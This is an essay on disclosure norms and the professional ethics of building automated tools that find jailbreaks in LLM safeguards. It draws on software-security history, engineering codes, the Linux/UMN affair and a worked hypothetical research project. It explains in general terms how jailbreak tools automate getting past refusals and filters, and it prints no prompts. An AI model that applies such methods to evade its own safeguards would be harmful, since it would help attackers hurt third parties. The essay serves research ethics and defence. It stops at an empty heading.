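# Responsible disclosure and ethical limits for research that builds tools to break LLM safeguards

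## Jailbreaks, jailbreak tools and the practice of disclosure

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer questions, write prose and produce working code. The knowledge that makes it useful to a pharmacist or a network administrator could also help someone make a poison or break into a network, so the companies that develop these models, called vendors, add safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help. Some researchers specialise in getting past these safeguards, and many of them now write software to do it. They want to find the weak points before criminals do, but the software works just as well for criminals. "Responsible disclosure" is the usual name for the customs on whom such researchers should inform about a finding, how long they should wait and how much they should publish. These customs come from software security and only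 partly fit LLMs.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

The most basic safeguard is training the model to decline dangerous requests. Vendors also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation as it happens and block it when the request or the answer looks harmful. In addition, they review usage records for patterns of misuse and can close the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's strongest models, describes these layers and states that none is a perfect defence alone. Vendors hope that an attacker who gets past one layer will run into the next.

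No filter separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but annoys more users, because the model refuses more reasonable work. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

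A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary enormously in how much they unlock. Many reach only into the safety margin, producing content the vendor would have been happy to allow. A narrow harmful jailbreak extracts one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so its user does not need a new jailbreak for each one. This matters most when doing harm takes several steps, because a narrow jailbreak may help with one step but not the next.

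At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Other models have done worse. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that used simple, publicly available techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

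### What turns a jailbreak into a tool

A jailbreak found by hand is a piece of text that works on certain models for a time. A jailbreak tool is software that finds or applies jailbreaks automatically. It can easily exploit a trick that works once in fifty attempts, which would be tedious to repeat by hand. It can also be rerun on new models or other vendors' models, and its user does not have to understand why the jailbreaks work.

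In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity that distinguishes knowledge of the attack itself from skill at handling LLMs. A jailbreak tool supplies only the skill. It does not add to the model's knowledge of breaking into networks, but it lets more people use that knowledge. The draft also rates how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, from zero for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to the full score for one that is already public. Releasing an easy-to-use tool raises both ratings.

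A tool that searches for jailbreaks raises different ethical questions from a single jailbreak. A researcher who finds one jailbreak mostly has to decide when to disclose it, since much of the danger ends once the vendor has blocked it. A search tool may still find new jailbreaks after the vendor's fix, so delaying its release does less to make it safe. Its builder therefore has to ask early, before there are any findings to report, whether the tool should exist and who should have access to it.

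Defenders want automation for the same reasons attackers do. NVIDIA's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are open-source programs that scan a model for weaknesses. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting AI flaws, published its report *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* because the jailbreak in it had become an automated test in both scanners. A vendor can run that test on every new model before launch, but anyone else can also run it on any model they can access.

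### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

People in software security had the same argument decades earlier. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, was created in 1988 in response to the first major virus outbreak on the internet, according to O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process*. It was meant to be a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker make a system do what it should not. In its early years, it dealt with vendors mostly out of public view.

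Many researchers thought that this secrecy protected vendors more than users. They favoured full disclosure, which means publishing every technical detail at once, sometimes with working attack code. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* recounts that the security researcher Wietse Venema was already arguing for it in 1992. A year later, he and Dan Farmer published a controversial paper on improving a site's security by breaking into it. The mailing list Bugtraq became the movement's main forum. Bassill's *Vulnerability disclosure* summarises the argument that vendors will not fix anything unless forced to, and that the people who run systems cannot defend against flaws they have not heard of.

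Opponents of publishing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) also had a valid concern. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a campaign to stop the practice, whose supporters argued that "script kiddies", attackers with little skill, would simply run the published exploits. The same concern applies to jailbreak tools.

In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities as a matter of course, including less serious ones, but it stopped short of full disclosure (CERT/CC, 2000). Most vendors and researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that it usually lasted a few months, and that finders could still share the flaw privately with other affected parties during that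 time. The embargo gives the vendor time to act and the finder an end date, so the vendor cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC acts as a go-between, which matters most when a flaw affects several vendors.

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls the word "responsible" too vague and adds that the goal should be to get users a fix, which may take more than telling the vendor. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes disclosure more practically, as a process in which whoever finds a flaw keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and whom else to inform until there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

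There is decent evidence that the system works for software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, cites research in which disclosure by outsiders improved security across various industries and greatly sped up the release of patches. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act now obliges software makers to have a disclosure process. None of this shows that the same system will work for jailbreaks, which differ from software flaws in several ways.

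### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

An LLM chooses its words partly by chance, so the same jailbreak prompt may succeed now and fail a minute later. Longpre and colleagues observe that such models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes it hard to judge whether a flaw is present or whether a fix has removed it. Vendors also change their hosted models, and users cannot see which version they are using. A researcher whose jailbreak has stopped working may not know whether the vendor fixed it, changed something unrelated, or did nothing. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) also notes deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system.

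Jailbreaks may work on services from more than one vendor. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reported two methods that worked, with almost the same wording, on services from most of the major vendors. It listed eight services for one method, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many services. Most vendors received notice on 6 March, but X did not receive it until 8 April. CERT/CC published the report on 25 April, so X had 17 days to respond and most vendors had 50.

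Software products can also share a flaw, but usually because they contain the same component, which its maintainer can repair. With a jailbreak, there may be no such component. CERT/CC faced an early form of this problem when it warned that crafted inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model to its data. It could not say whom to coordinate with, since the inventors of the method could not repair anyone's deployed system.

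A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty line and leaving everything else alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that patching an AI model may require expensive retraining, or may not be feasible. Adding a filter is quicker, but it can also block harmless requests. After the report that led to the brief suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company similarly launched the model with a very broad biology filter, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to let innocent uses through.

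Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are close, since defenders could block each known class quickly and still never finish the work. Hosted models have an advantage over much traditional software, because the vendor can change the service for everyone at once without waiting for customers to install anything. Open-weight models lack this advantage because anyone can download their files, and the maker cannot recall or repair the copies.

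The most important ethical difference between a jailbreak and a software flaw is who gets hurt. A software flaw typically exposes the people who run the product, or the vendor's own machines. With a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the victim may never have used the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and planning attacks. Google (2023) made a similar distinction in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. The bounty covered hidden instructions that change a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session. That scope is coherent for the security of Google's products, but it leaves out everyone whom the output of a jailbroken session might harm.

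This also removes part of the old case for full disclosure. An administrator who reads about a hole in a server can close it or switch the server off, but the target of a scam written with a jailbroken model's help can't fix the model or shut it down. Publishing a jailbreak can still pressure the vendor and help the public judge how far to trust the safeguards, but it gives the likely victims very little to act on.

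### The case for treating them alike

Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA in 2023, argue that AI is simply a type of software, and that its makers should start with the security community's existing practices, including standard identifiers for vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, state the principle behind this view, that an attack should be judged by whether it violates a security goal, whatever its mechanism. If a command leaks private data, the vendor has a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model.

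For leaked data this seems plainly right, and vendors mostly agree. Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Where a policy described an AI flaw by the goal it violated, such as control over access to data, the flaw was in scope in 91% of mentions. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 mentions. Piao and colleagues suggest this is because the expectation that a product should prevent harm by its own users is new with AI. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker, for example, to stop it from improving the grammar of an abusive letter.

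The main question is whether "the model must not help with this" counts as a security goal. There is a good argument that it does, since a vendor that trains its model to refuse, builds filters around it and describes both in public has set that goal itself. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly enough to include breaches of this goal, as conditions or behaviours that allow an explicit or implicit safety or security policy to be violated. CERT/CC issued its 2025 warning as an ordinary vulnerability note. DeepSeek, one of the vendors it notified, replied that the finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but promised to keep improving its protections.

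Most of the differences also have precedents in software. Programmers have always had to deal with intermittent faults. CERT/CC's guide describes household devices that remain unsafe until they get new firmware or are physically replaced, which may never happen. Open-weight models are in a similar position. Software flaws can also harm outsiders, as when attackers use hijacked devices to flood other people's websites with traffic. Lai and Spring grant that some AI problems are different in practice even where they are similar in concept.

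The analogy between jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities is persuasive on whether to report a jailbreak, but weaker on when it is safe to publish one. A software embargo normally ends with a patch that the finder can test, whereas a vendor can usually only reduce how often a jailbreak succeeds. If a tool generates new jailbreaks, a low success rate for the old ones is little evidence that the next ones will fail.

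## What engineering codes of ethics ask of people who build jailbreak tools

Disclosure customs mostly deal with what happens after someone has found a flaw. They are less helpful for deciding whether to write a jailbreak tool, or how open to be with a vendor while testing it. Professional codes of ethics apply at this earlier stage too, since they cover everything an engineer does at work. None of the codes below mentions jailbreaks, so applying them takes some interpretation.

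### What the main codes require

The code that fits best comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing researchers and professionals. Under this code, they should avoid harm, which ACM (2018) defines as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. People whose work causes unintended harm must undo or reduce it as far as they can. When harm is an intentional part of a system, they must ensure that the harm is ethically justified.

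A jailbreak tool falls between these two cases. Its builder deliberately makes a model produce dangerous answers but does not want anyone to act on them. The stricter rule seems right, because the tool's whole function is to get past safeguards. If so, the builder needs a justification before writing the code.

According to the ACM code, the best option may be not to build a system whose misuse is predictable. The code also calls for extraordinary care with risks in machine learning systems, and says that developers should frequently reassess a system whose future risks they can't reliably predict, or not deploy it. A jailbreak search tool fits that description rather well, since its builder can't know how it will perform against next year's models.

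ACM's code does not prohibit all attack software. Its booklet gives a hypothetical case in which a security team writes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy criminal services at a hosting company that has refused every request to remove them. ACM concludes that the worm can be consistent with the code because the targets are clearly malicious and other approaches have failed. The team must still take precautions to protect the company's innocent customers.

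A second invented case is closer to the problem of jailbreak tools. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links three anonymised data sets, and wants to release its source code so that others can check it. The data would stay private, but anyone with the code might be able to identify the people in it. ACM advises Quinn's team to consult its ethics board first. It warns that the board may lack the expertise to see that releasing the code amounts to releasing the merged data, and suggests sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms. Similarly, a researcher who withholds a list of jailbreaks but publishes the program that generates them still gives others the means to produce them.

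The ACM code also requires computing professionals who access someone else's system to have a reasonable belief that the owner would authorise the access, or a compelling belief that it serves the public good. Public availability is not enough by itself, so being able to open a chatbot account does not entitle a researcher to run thousands of automated attacks through it.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a much shorter code. IEEE members agree to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger it. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also puts public safety first, but has more detailed rules about what engineers owe to clients and employers. Those rules are a better fit for a tester hired by a vendor than for an independent researcher.

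In Britain, the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) is the most explicit about misuse. A new fifth principle, which the Engineering Council (2026) links to fast-moving technologies such as AI, asks engineers to anticipate how people might misuse a technology and to take proportionate precautions where the harm could be serious or irreversible. A tool that gets a model to swear, for example, does not need the same precautions as one that gets it to help with a weapon. Releasing a jailbreak tool can be irreversible, because a researcher cannot recall a program that strangers have already copied.

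### The Menlo Report's principles for research

These codes are for professionals in general. For computer security research in particular, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of biomedical and behavioural research. They kept its three principles and added a fourth:

- Respect for persons means that people take part in research voluntarily and with informed consent. It also covers people who are not the targets of the research but feel its effects.
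- Beneficence means assessing risks and benefits systematically, then making the probable benefits as large and the probable harms as small as possible.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means checking which laws and contracts apply, being open about methods and results, and accepting responsibility for one's actions.

Perhaps the report's most important change concerns which projects need ethical scrutiny. US ethics boards traditionally ask whether a study has human subjects, meaning living people whom the researchers interact with or hold private information about. A project that only sends prompts to a language model has none, so a board might decide there is nothing to review. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues argue for asking instead whether the research could harm people, as a jailbreak tool plainly could. They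 also say researchers should point out risks themselves rather than rely on a board to spot them.

*The Menlo Report* treats the publication of vulnerabilities as a matter of justice. Attackers may exploit a published flaw faster than defenders can fix it, so they might gain more than developers or users in the short term, though this balance changes over time. With jailbreaks, some of the burden also falls on people who neither develop nor use the model.

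### Turning integrity into duties that others can check

All four codes call for integrity, which is hard to verify in another person. *The Menlo Report* uses the definition from Stephen Carter's book *Integrity*, which is to work out what is right, act on it even when doing so hurts one's own interests, and say openly that one is doing so. The last part is the most useful to outsiders because they can compare what researchers said with what they did. For someone building a jailbreak tool, integrity involves about six duties.

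Claims about the tool must be true. IEEE asks members to be honest and realistic in stating claims based on the available data. Researchers who say their tool "breaks every major model" should have tested every major model, and they should report how many attempts each success took. NSPE treats omitting a material fact as a way of deceiving the public, and says technical reports should carry the date at which they were current. The date is essential for a hosted model because the vendor may change the model soon after the test.

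Researchers must also report limits and failures, including the models the tool failed to break and any apparent successes that turned out to be harmless text. NSPE requires engineers to acknowledge their errors, so a researcher who learns that a headline result came from a scoring mistake has to correct it. ACM asks for full disclosure of a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", so a builder can tell the vendor everything the tool does without releasing it to the public.

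The duty to be honest with the vendor is less clear, because a jailbreak may itself involve telling the model something false. The clauses on deception are about misleading people, and a false statement in a test prompt need not mislead any person. Researchers do mislead people if they open an account under a false name, conceal their plan to build an attack tool when applying for research access, or report one jailbreak as an isolated discovery when they have a program that can produce hundreds. They owe ethics boards and journal reviewers the same honesty, especially about what other people could do with the tool.

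Researchers should declare funding and other interests even when these have not affected the work. The ACM code covers perceived conflicts of interest as well as real ones, and the NSPE code requires engineers who make paid statements on technical matters to identify whom they are speaking for. A company that sells safety filters benefits when a model's built-in safeguards look weak, while a researcher with a grant from the model's vendor may be tempted to judge it leniently. Declaring such interests helps readers decide which findings to check more closely, though the interests alone don't make the findings wrong.

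ACM also says people should honour their commitments. In this field, those typically include keeping to an embargo, deleting dangerous outputs and not sharing special access to a model. Others can check most of these commitments against dates or records.

The sixth duty is to act consistently with the stated purpose. It isn't worded quite this way in any of the codes, but it follows from Carter's definition. It may be the most revealing check, because anyone can claim a good purpose. Researchers who say they built a tool to help vendors should tell the vendors before a conference audience, and should not sell copies to anonymous buyers.

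### A warning from the Linux kernel

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They were testing whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into an important open-source project this way. In a message to the kernel mailing list, Machek (2021) quoted the Linux Technical Advisory Board's finding that the researchers had sent the patches under false identities.

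The experiment had a defensible purpose, much like that of someone who builds a jailbreak tool. But it tested the people who review patches as much as it tested the code, and it did so without their consent. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) notes that both the experiment's researchers and their university's ethics board had missed the connection to human subjects research. The researchers eventually withdrew their paper on the experiment.

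The dispute did not break out until April 2021, when an honest mistake set it off. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, another Minnesota developer had posted a buggy patch that came from an experimental code-analysis tool. Kernel developers suspected that the deception was continuing. On 21 April, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced that Linux had banned the whole university from contributing and that the department had suspended the research.

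The deception also created extra work for the people deceived. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the university. In May, the department apologised again for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). According to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board recommended that the university review patches internally before submitting them, and proposed working with researchers on a best-practice guide.

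The affair shows how deception can hurt researchers who had no part in it. Once the kernel developers knew some Minnesota patches were fakes, they could no longer assume a bad patch was an accident. A vendor that catches one jailbreak researcher using false identities has similar reason to distrust the next report from the same laboratory.

Deception is sometimes acceptable in research. *The Menlo Report* describes when US rules let an ethics board waive informed consent. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable to carry out without the waiver. Where appropriate, the subjects must also receive an explanation afterwards. Most jailbreak research does not need a waiver because its target is a model. A study of whether a vendor's staff notice an attack would need one because the staff would be the subjects. The researchers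 could also ask a senior manager at the vendor to agree to the test without warning the staff.

### When a promise of silence meets a duty to warn

Suppose a researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal certain information, to test a vendor's model. The researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gives real help with violent attacks, and the vendor does not fix it. Keeping to the NDA now conflicts with warning people about the danger, and the codes resolve this conflict differently.

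| Code | What comes first | Confidentiality | Warning others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | The public good | Protect it, except for evidence of a breach of law, an organisation's rules or the code; then tell only the appropriate authorities | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act |
| IEEE | Public safety, health and welfare | No clause | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public |
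| NSPE | Public safety, health and welfare | Reveal nothing without the client's or employer's consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the client or employer and any other appropriate authority |
| Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering | No ranking of the five principles; health and safety are "a leading priority" | Respect it | Draw attention to hazards; report unsafe practice inside or outside the workplace |

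The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code is the clearest on when disclosure overrides confidentiality. Its confidentiality rule exempts disclosures that the code requires, so the duty to notify an authority takes priority. But that duty arises only when someone has overruled the engineer and life or property is in danger. Unlike a jailbreak that produces insults, the one discussed here would probably qualify.

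Under the ACM code, much depends on whether the vendor's inaction breaches the code. It arguably does if the vendor ignores the report, since ACM expects computing professionals to build monitoring, patching and vulnerability reporting into their systems. The case is much weaker if the vendor is trying to fix the problem and failing. The IEEE code seems to favour a warning, but does not specify who should receive it or what to do about a signed contract. *The Menlo Report* tells researchers to respect contracts as well as laws. If laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, it requires researchers to have an ethically defensible justification for their actions and to accept the consequences.

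None of this permits publishing the jailbreak. The ACM and NSPE codes both direct confidential information to an appropriate authority, and a researcher can warn that a model has a serious unfixed weakness without explaining how to exploit it. This removes much of the apparent conflict between warning others and keeping information confidential. The conflict remains when an NDA forbids even mentioning that the weakness exists, as some bug bounty terms may.

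A researcher can best deal with conflicts between an NDA and public safety before signing, by asking for an end date and an exception for serious danger to the public, and refusing to sign without them. Breaking an NDA after an unforeseen emergency may be justifiable, but signing one with the intention of breaking it is dishonest. In either case, a professional code does not guarantee protection against a lawsuit.

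### Judging by consequences and judging by rights

People can agree on the facts of a disclosure case and still disagree about what to do. Kohno, Acar and Loh explore this with invented dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In one dilemma, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that nobody can patch because its manufacturer no longer exists. Patients depend on the implant, and new patients are still receiving it. They stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw and that the field would learn nothing from hearing about it. The researchers must choose between disclosing the flaw to everyone and keeping it secret.

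Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Disclosure would frighten patients, and some might refuse the implant or have it removed, losing the ten years of life it would have given them. Since there are no attacks to prevent, silence has better consequences. Deontologists start from duties and rights. Patients have a right to make an informed choice about a device in their bodies, and silence denies them that choice even if it leaves them better off. On this view, the researchers should disclose.

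A jailbreak for an open-weight model is similarly hard to patch. But criminals may well use it, so publishing the details has worse consequences than in the implant case. The people with a choice to make are also different, mainly the businesses that run the model, which can add a filter or switch models. Their right to know therefore seems strongest, and the researchers could respect it by describing the weakness to them privately. Kohno and colleagues exclude this option in the implant case by assuming that anything told to a large enough group will leak. That assumption could easily be true for a popular open-weight model.

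Consequences can also be a reason to disclose a flaw. In another of their dilemmas, a member of a conference's reviewing committee reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in a product made by the reviewer's own employer. The fix will take a long time, so telling the company immediately could protect its users, but it would break the reviewer's promise to keep submissions confidential. Kohno and colleagues point out that a real reviewer could take the problem to the conference's chairs. Researchers can spare the reviewer this dilemma by informing the vendor before they submit a paper.

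The scenarios are deliberately unrealistic, with two options and almost no uncertainty. Real disputes about jailbreaks are often about facts, such as how likely criminals are to use a tool. The frameworks still help a committee see whether its members disagree about the probable harm or about whether harm is what matters most. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against using a framework to justify a decision they have already made, and add that sometimes the answer to a proposed project is no.

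### Do codes and ethics statements make any difference?

A sceptic could object that the codes are vague, rarely enforced and not binding on people outside the professional societies. Some of this is clearly right. ACM states that its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering say their principles are not rules.

Formal enforcement is rare. In a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, an ACM committee reported 5 to 10 complaints a year under ACM's code of ethics, of which 2 to 5 were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. By comparison, there were about 100 complaints a year about publications, of which about 35 were actionable. These figures do not show whether the code changes behaviour, since few complaints could mean that most people comply or that few report violations.

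ACM's enforcement procedure is poorly suited to jailbreak tools. Its rules, as they stood in 2022, cover complaints about members, and people normally have to complain within 180 days of the violation. Criminals might not start using a published tool until long after that. If a case goes to the full ACM Council, three-quarters of its members must vote for any penalty. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and can include a ban on publishing with ACM, which could seriously damage an academic career.

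But bodies other than professional societies can also apply these standards. In the Linux case, the kernel community imposed the ban and the university suspended the research. Kohno and colleagues report that leading security conferences now refer to *The Menlo Report* in their calls for papers, and that some have added ethics reviewers. In Britain, the Engineering Council requires the engineering institutions it licenses to keep their codes consistent with the *Statement of Ethical Principles*. The Institution of Civil Engineers, a British professional body, overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI, according to ICE (2026).

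Vague ethical principles are easier to apply when they are turned into specific questions. For example, it is easier to establish whether researchers told the vendor who was paying them than whether they acted with integrity. A vendor or funder can also ask this of researchers who don't belong to a professional body, and use the answer to decide whether to work with them. The codes offer little protection against someone who releases a tool anonymously and wants nothing from any institution, which is a serious gap because one such person can do a great deal of damage.

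The complaint that ethics statements in research papers are boilerplate is fair when the statements are too vague to check. "We followed responsible disclosure practices," for example, is close to worthless. A statement that gives the date each vendor received the report, the source of the funding and the material withheld is much more useful, because a vendor or funder could contradict it. Kohno and colleagues explain that, on a Kantian view, completing an ethics review solely because the university requires it is not a moral act. For people whom a jailbreak tool might hurt, the more practical concern is whether the researchers changed anything about the project because of the review.

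## Deciding whether to build the tool and getting permission to test

An outside review is most likely to change a project before anyone has written any code. Once a jailbreak tool works, its builders have put months into it and usually have a paper planned, and copies of the program can leak. Before starting, a team should write down its answers to six questions:

- What will defenders learn that they can act on?
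- Would an existing tool or benchmark (a standard set of test questions) do?
- How much would the tool add for an attacker?
- Which areas of harm will the tests leave out?
- What result would stop the work?
- Who outside the team will review the plan?

None of the professional codes contains this list. Written answers make it harder for the team to change its reasons later without anyone noticing.

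### The running case

The example from here on is an invented project in which three university researchers want to build a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. They plan to test it on three hosted models from different vendors, called A, B and C, and on one open-weight model that they can run on the university's computers.

The tests use 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none of them about weapons. Of these, 80 are about fraud, 60 about harassment, and 60 about minor cyber misuse, such as snooping on a housemate's browsing.

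### What defenders would learn

Vendors already know that leading models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which is what the team first says the tool will show. Another demonstration might produce a paper, but it wouldn't help a vendor decide what to do.

After some argument, the researchers settle on a better question, which is how long the tool takes to find new jailbreaks after a vendor blocks the earlier ones. The answer would help a vendor judge whether its fix covers a whole class of attacks or only the reported wording. The team can study this on the open-weight model by adding a filter itself, and on the hosted models by retesting after each vendor's fix.

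This question also gives the team a reason to build something, since testing a fixed list of old jailbreaks could not answer it. The researchers should still check how much they can do with existing scanners such as Garak and PyRIT. In the running case, one of these can already send the requests and record the answers, so they write only the part that searches again after a fix. If the scanner had also handled that well enough, they should have used it instead of building a tool.

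A public benchmark saves the team from writing new harmful requests and lets others compare results. But vendors may have trained their models to refuse those particular requests, so the team plans to reword a small sample to check for this.

### What attackers would gain

Uplift is what a jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what other tools already allow, so it changes as those tools change. Anthropic's draft severity scale uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have given attackers a great deal of uplift, but the same jailbreak would give them none today because every scanner detects the flaw.

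Uplift is probably small for the 200 requests in the running case, because criminals can write scam messages without AI and can get open-weight models whose safeguards have already been removed. The tool would add especially little for the team's own open-weight model, since anyone who has downloaded it can retrain it to stop refusing. It could add more for the hosted models if they are more capable and attackers have no other way to remove their safeguards.

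The test requests don't limit what the tool can do. Someone with a copy could replace them with requests about weapons, and the search would run the same way. The team therefore has to estimate uplift for the worst plausible use of the tool, which is much harder than estimating it for the planned tests. Because they cannot rule out serious uplift, they keep the code on a restricted server and do not promise a public release.

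### What to leave out

The researchers exclude requests about weapons to avoid producing dangerous answers. They also exclude sexual content involving children, which can be illegal even to possess. Harassment requests must name invented victims, and fraud requests must not imitate real companies.

These exclusions make the research less informative. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) observed that researchers who fear repercussions may study harmless attacks and neglect more important ones. A test can easily become too mild to be useful. Anthropic's filters, for example, treat scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk work that the company would often prefer to allow, so getting a model to help with that would show very little about its defences.

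Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems are at the other end of Anthropic's list, and a good answer to a request for either could be dangerous in itself. The team looks for requests in between, which vendors clearly forbid but which would do limited damage if answered in full. For example, it keeps a request for a scam email to an invented pensioner but drops one for working malware. The results will not support claims about weapons, partly because some vendors use separate filters for those topics.

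### When to stop

A stopping rule is useful only if the team writes it before seeing any results, because a frightening result is also an exciting one. The researchers agree on three conditions:

- If the existing scanner finds new jailbreaks after a fix as quickly as their own program does in a pilot, they will abandon the new program.
- If a single jailbreak works on more than half of the requests in each harm area for any hosted model, they will stop testing that model and tell the vendor. The jailbreak might be universal, and further searching would create more dangerous material without making the report much more urgent.
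- If an answer contains something clearly more dangerous than its request called for, they will pause all testing until an outside reviewer has looked at the plan again.

The one-half threshold is arbitrary, and another team might reasonably choose one-third. Setting a number in advance still helps, because otherwise the researchers would have to decide what counts as alarming when they most wanted to continue.

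### Why an ethics board may not review the project

A US university ethics board, the obvious outside reviewer, may decline to review the project because it involves no human subjects. The board would have a role if the team paid people to rate harmful answers or recruited novices to see whether the tool helped them.

Even then, a board might not consider the tool's main danger. Under the Common Rule, the US regulations that govern these boards, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. A stranger's misuse of the tool two years later could easily be such an effect. The board might therefore review the consent form for the people rating answers carefully and never discuss who else could get the tool.

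In the running case, the board replies that the project needs no approval. This reply settles whether human-subjects rules apply, but not whether the project is safe, so the researchers cannot honestly write that the board approved it.

The team recruits two other reviewers. One is a security researcher at another university who can check the uplift estimate, and the other is a bank fraud investigator who knows what criminals already use. Neither will co-author the paper. Either can halt the tests, because an enthusiastic team might ignore reviewers who could only give advice.

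Given these answers, the researchers can start on the open-weight model after checking its licence, but they need permission before testing the hosted models.

### What vendors' rules allow

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Longpre and colleagues explain that violating it also violates the terms of service, so the vendor can close the account or take legal action. These policies are meant to deter criminals, but they also apply to researchers who do the same things for better reasons.

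OpenAI's terms forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" and to extract output automatically. A jailbreak tool does both. OpenAI's list of uses it may prohibit also includes attempts to get around its safeguards, along with terrorism and weapons development.

Anthropic's usage policy exempts security research from its rules on hacking tools if the researchers own the system, have its owner's authorisation, or work within an authorised bug bounty or disclosure policy. The last option looks unpromising for the running case, because the February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* does not cover "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and the company's May 2026 bug bounty policy does not cover jailbreaks.

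Both documents still invite people to report jailbreaks by email. That invitation doesn't clearly permit searching for them, let alone with software. Anyone can use Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but the running case is mostly about fraud and harassment.

Automation can be a problem even when a vendor welcomes testing. Anthropic tells researchers in its bug bounty policy to avoid tools that generate substantial traffic. If the team's program tried 50 versions of each of its 200 requests, it would send 10,000 prompts to each hosted model. A vendor that agreed to "some jailbreak testing" might reasonably object to that many.

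Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in force in November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. They also identified particular complications for security research. The team therefore has to read each vendor's terms and save dated copies, since the terms may change during the project.

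### Account bans and researcher programmes

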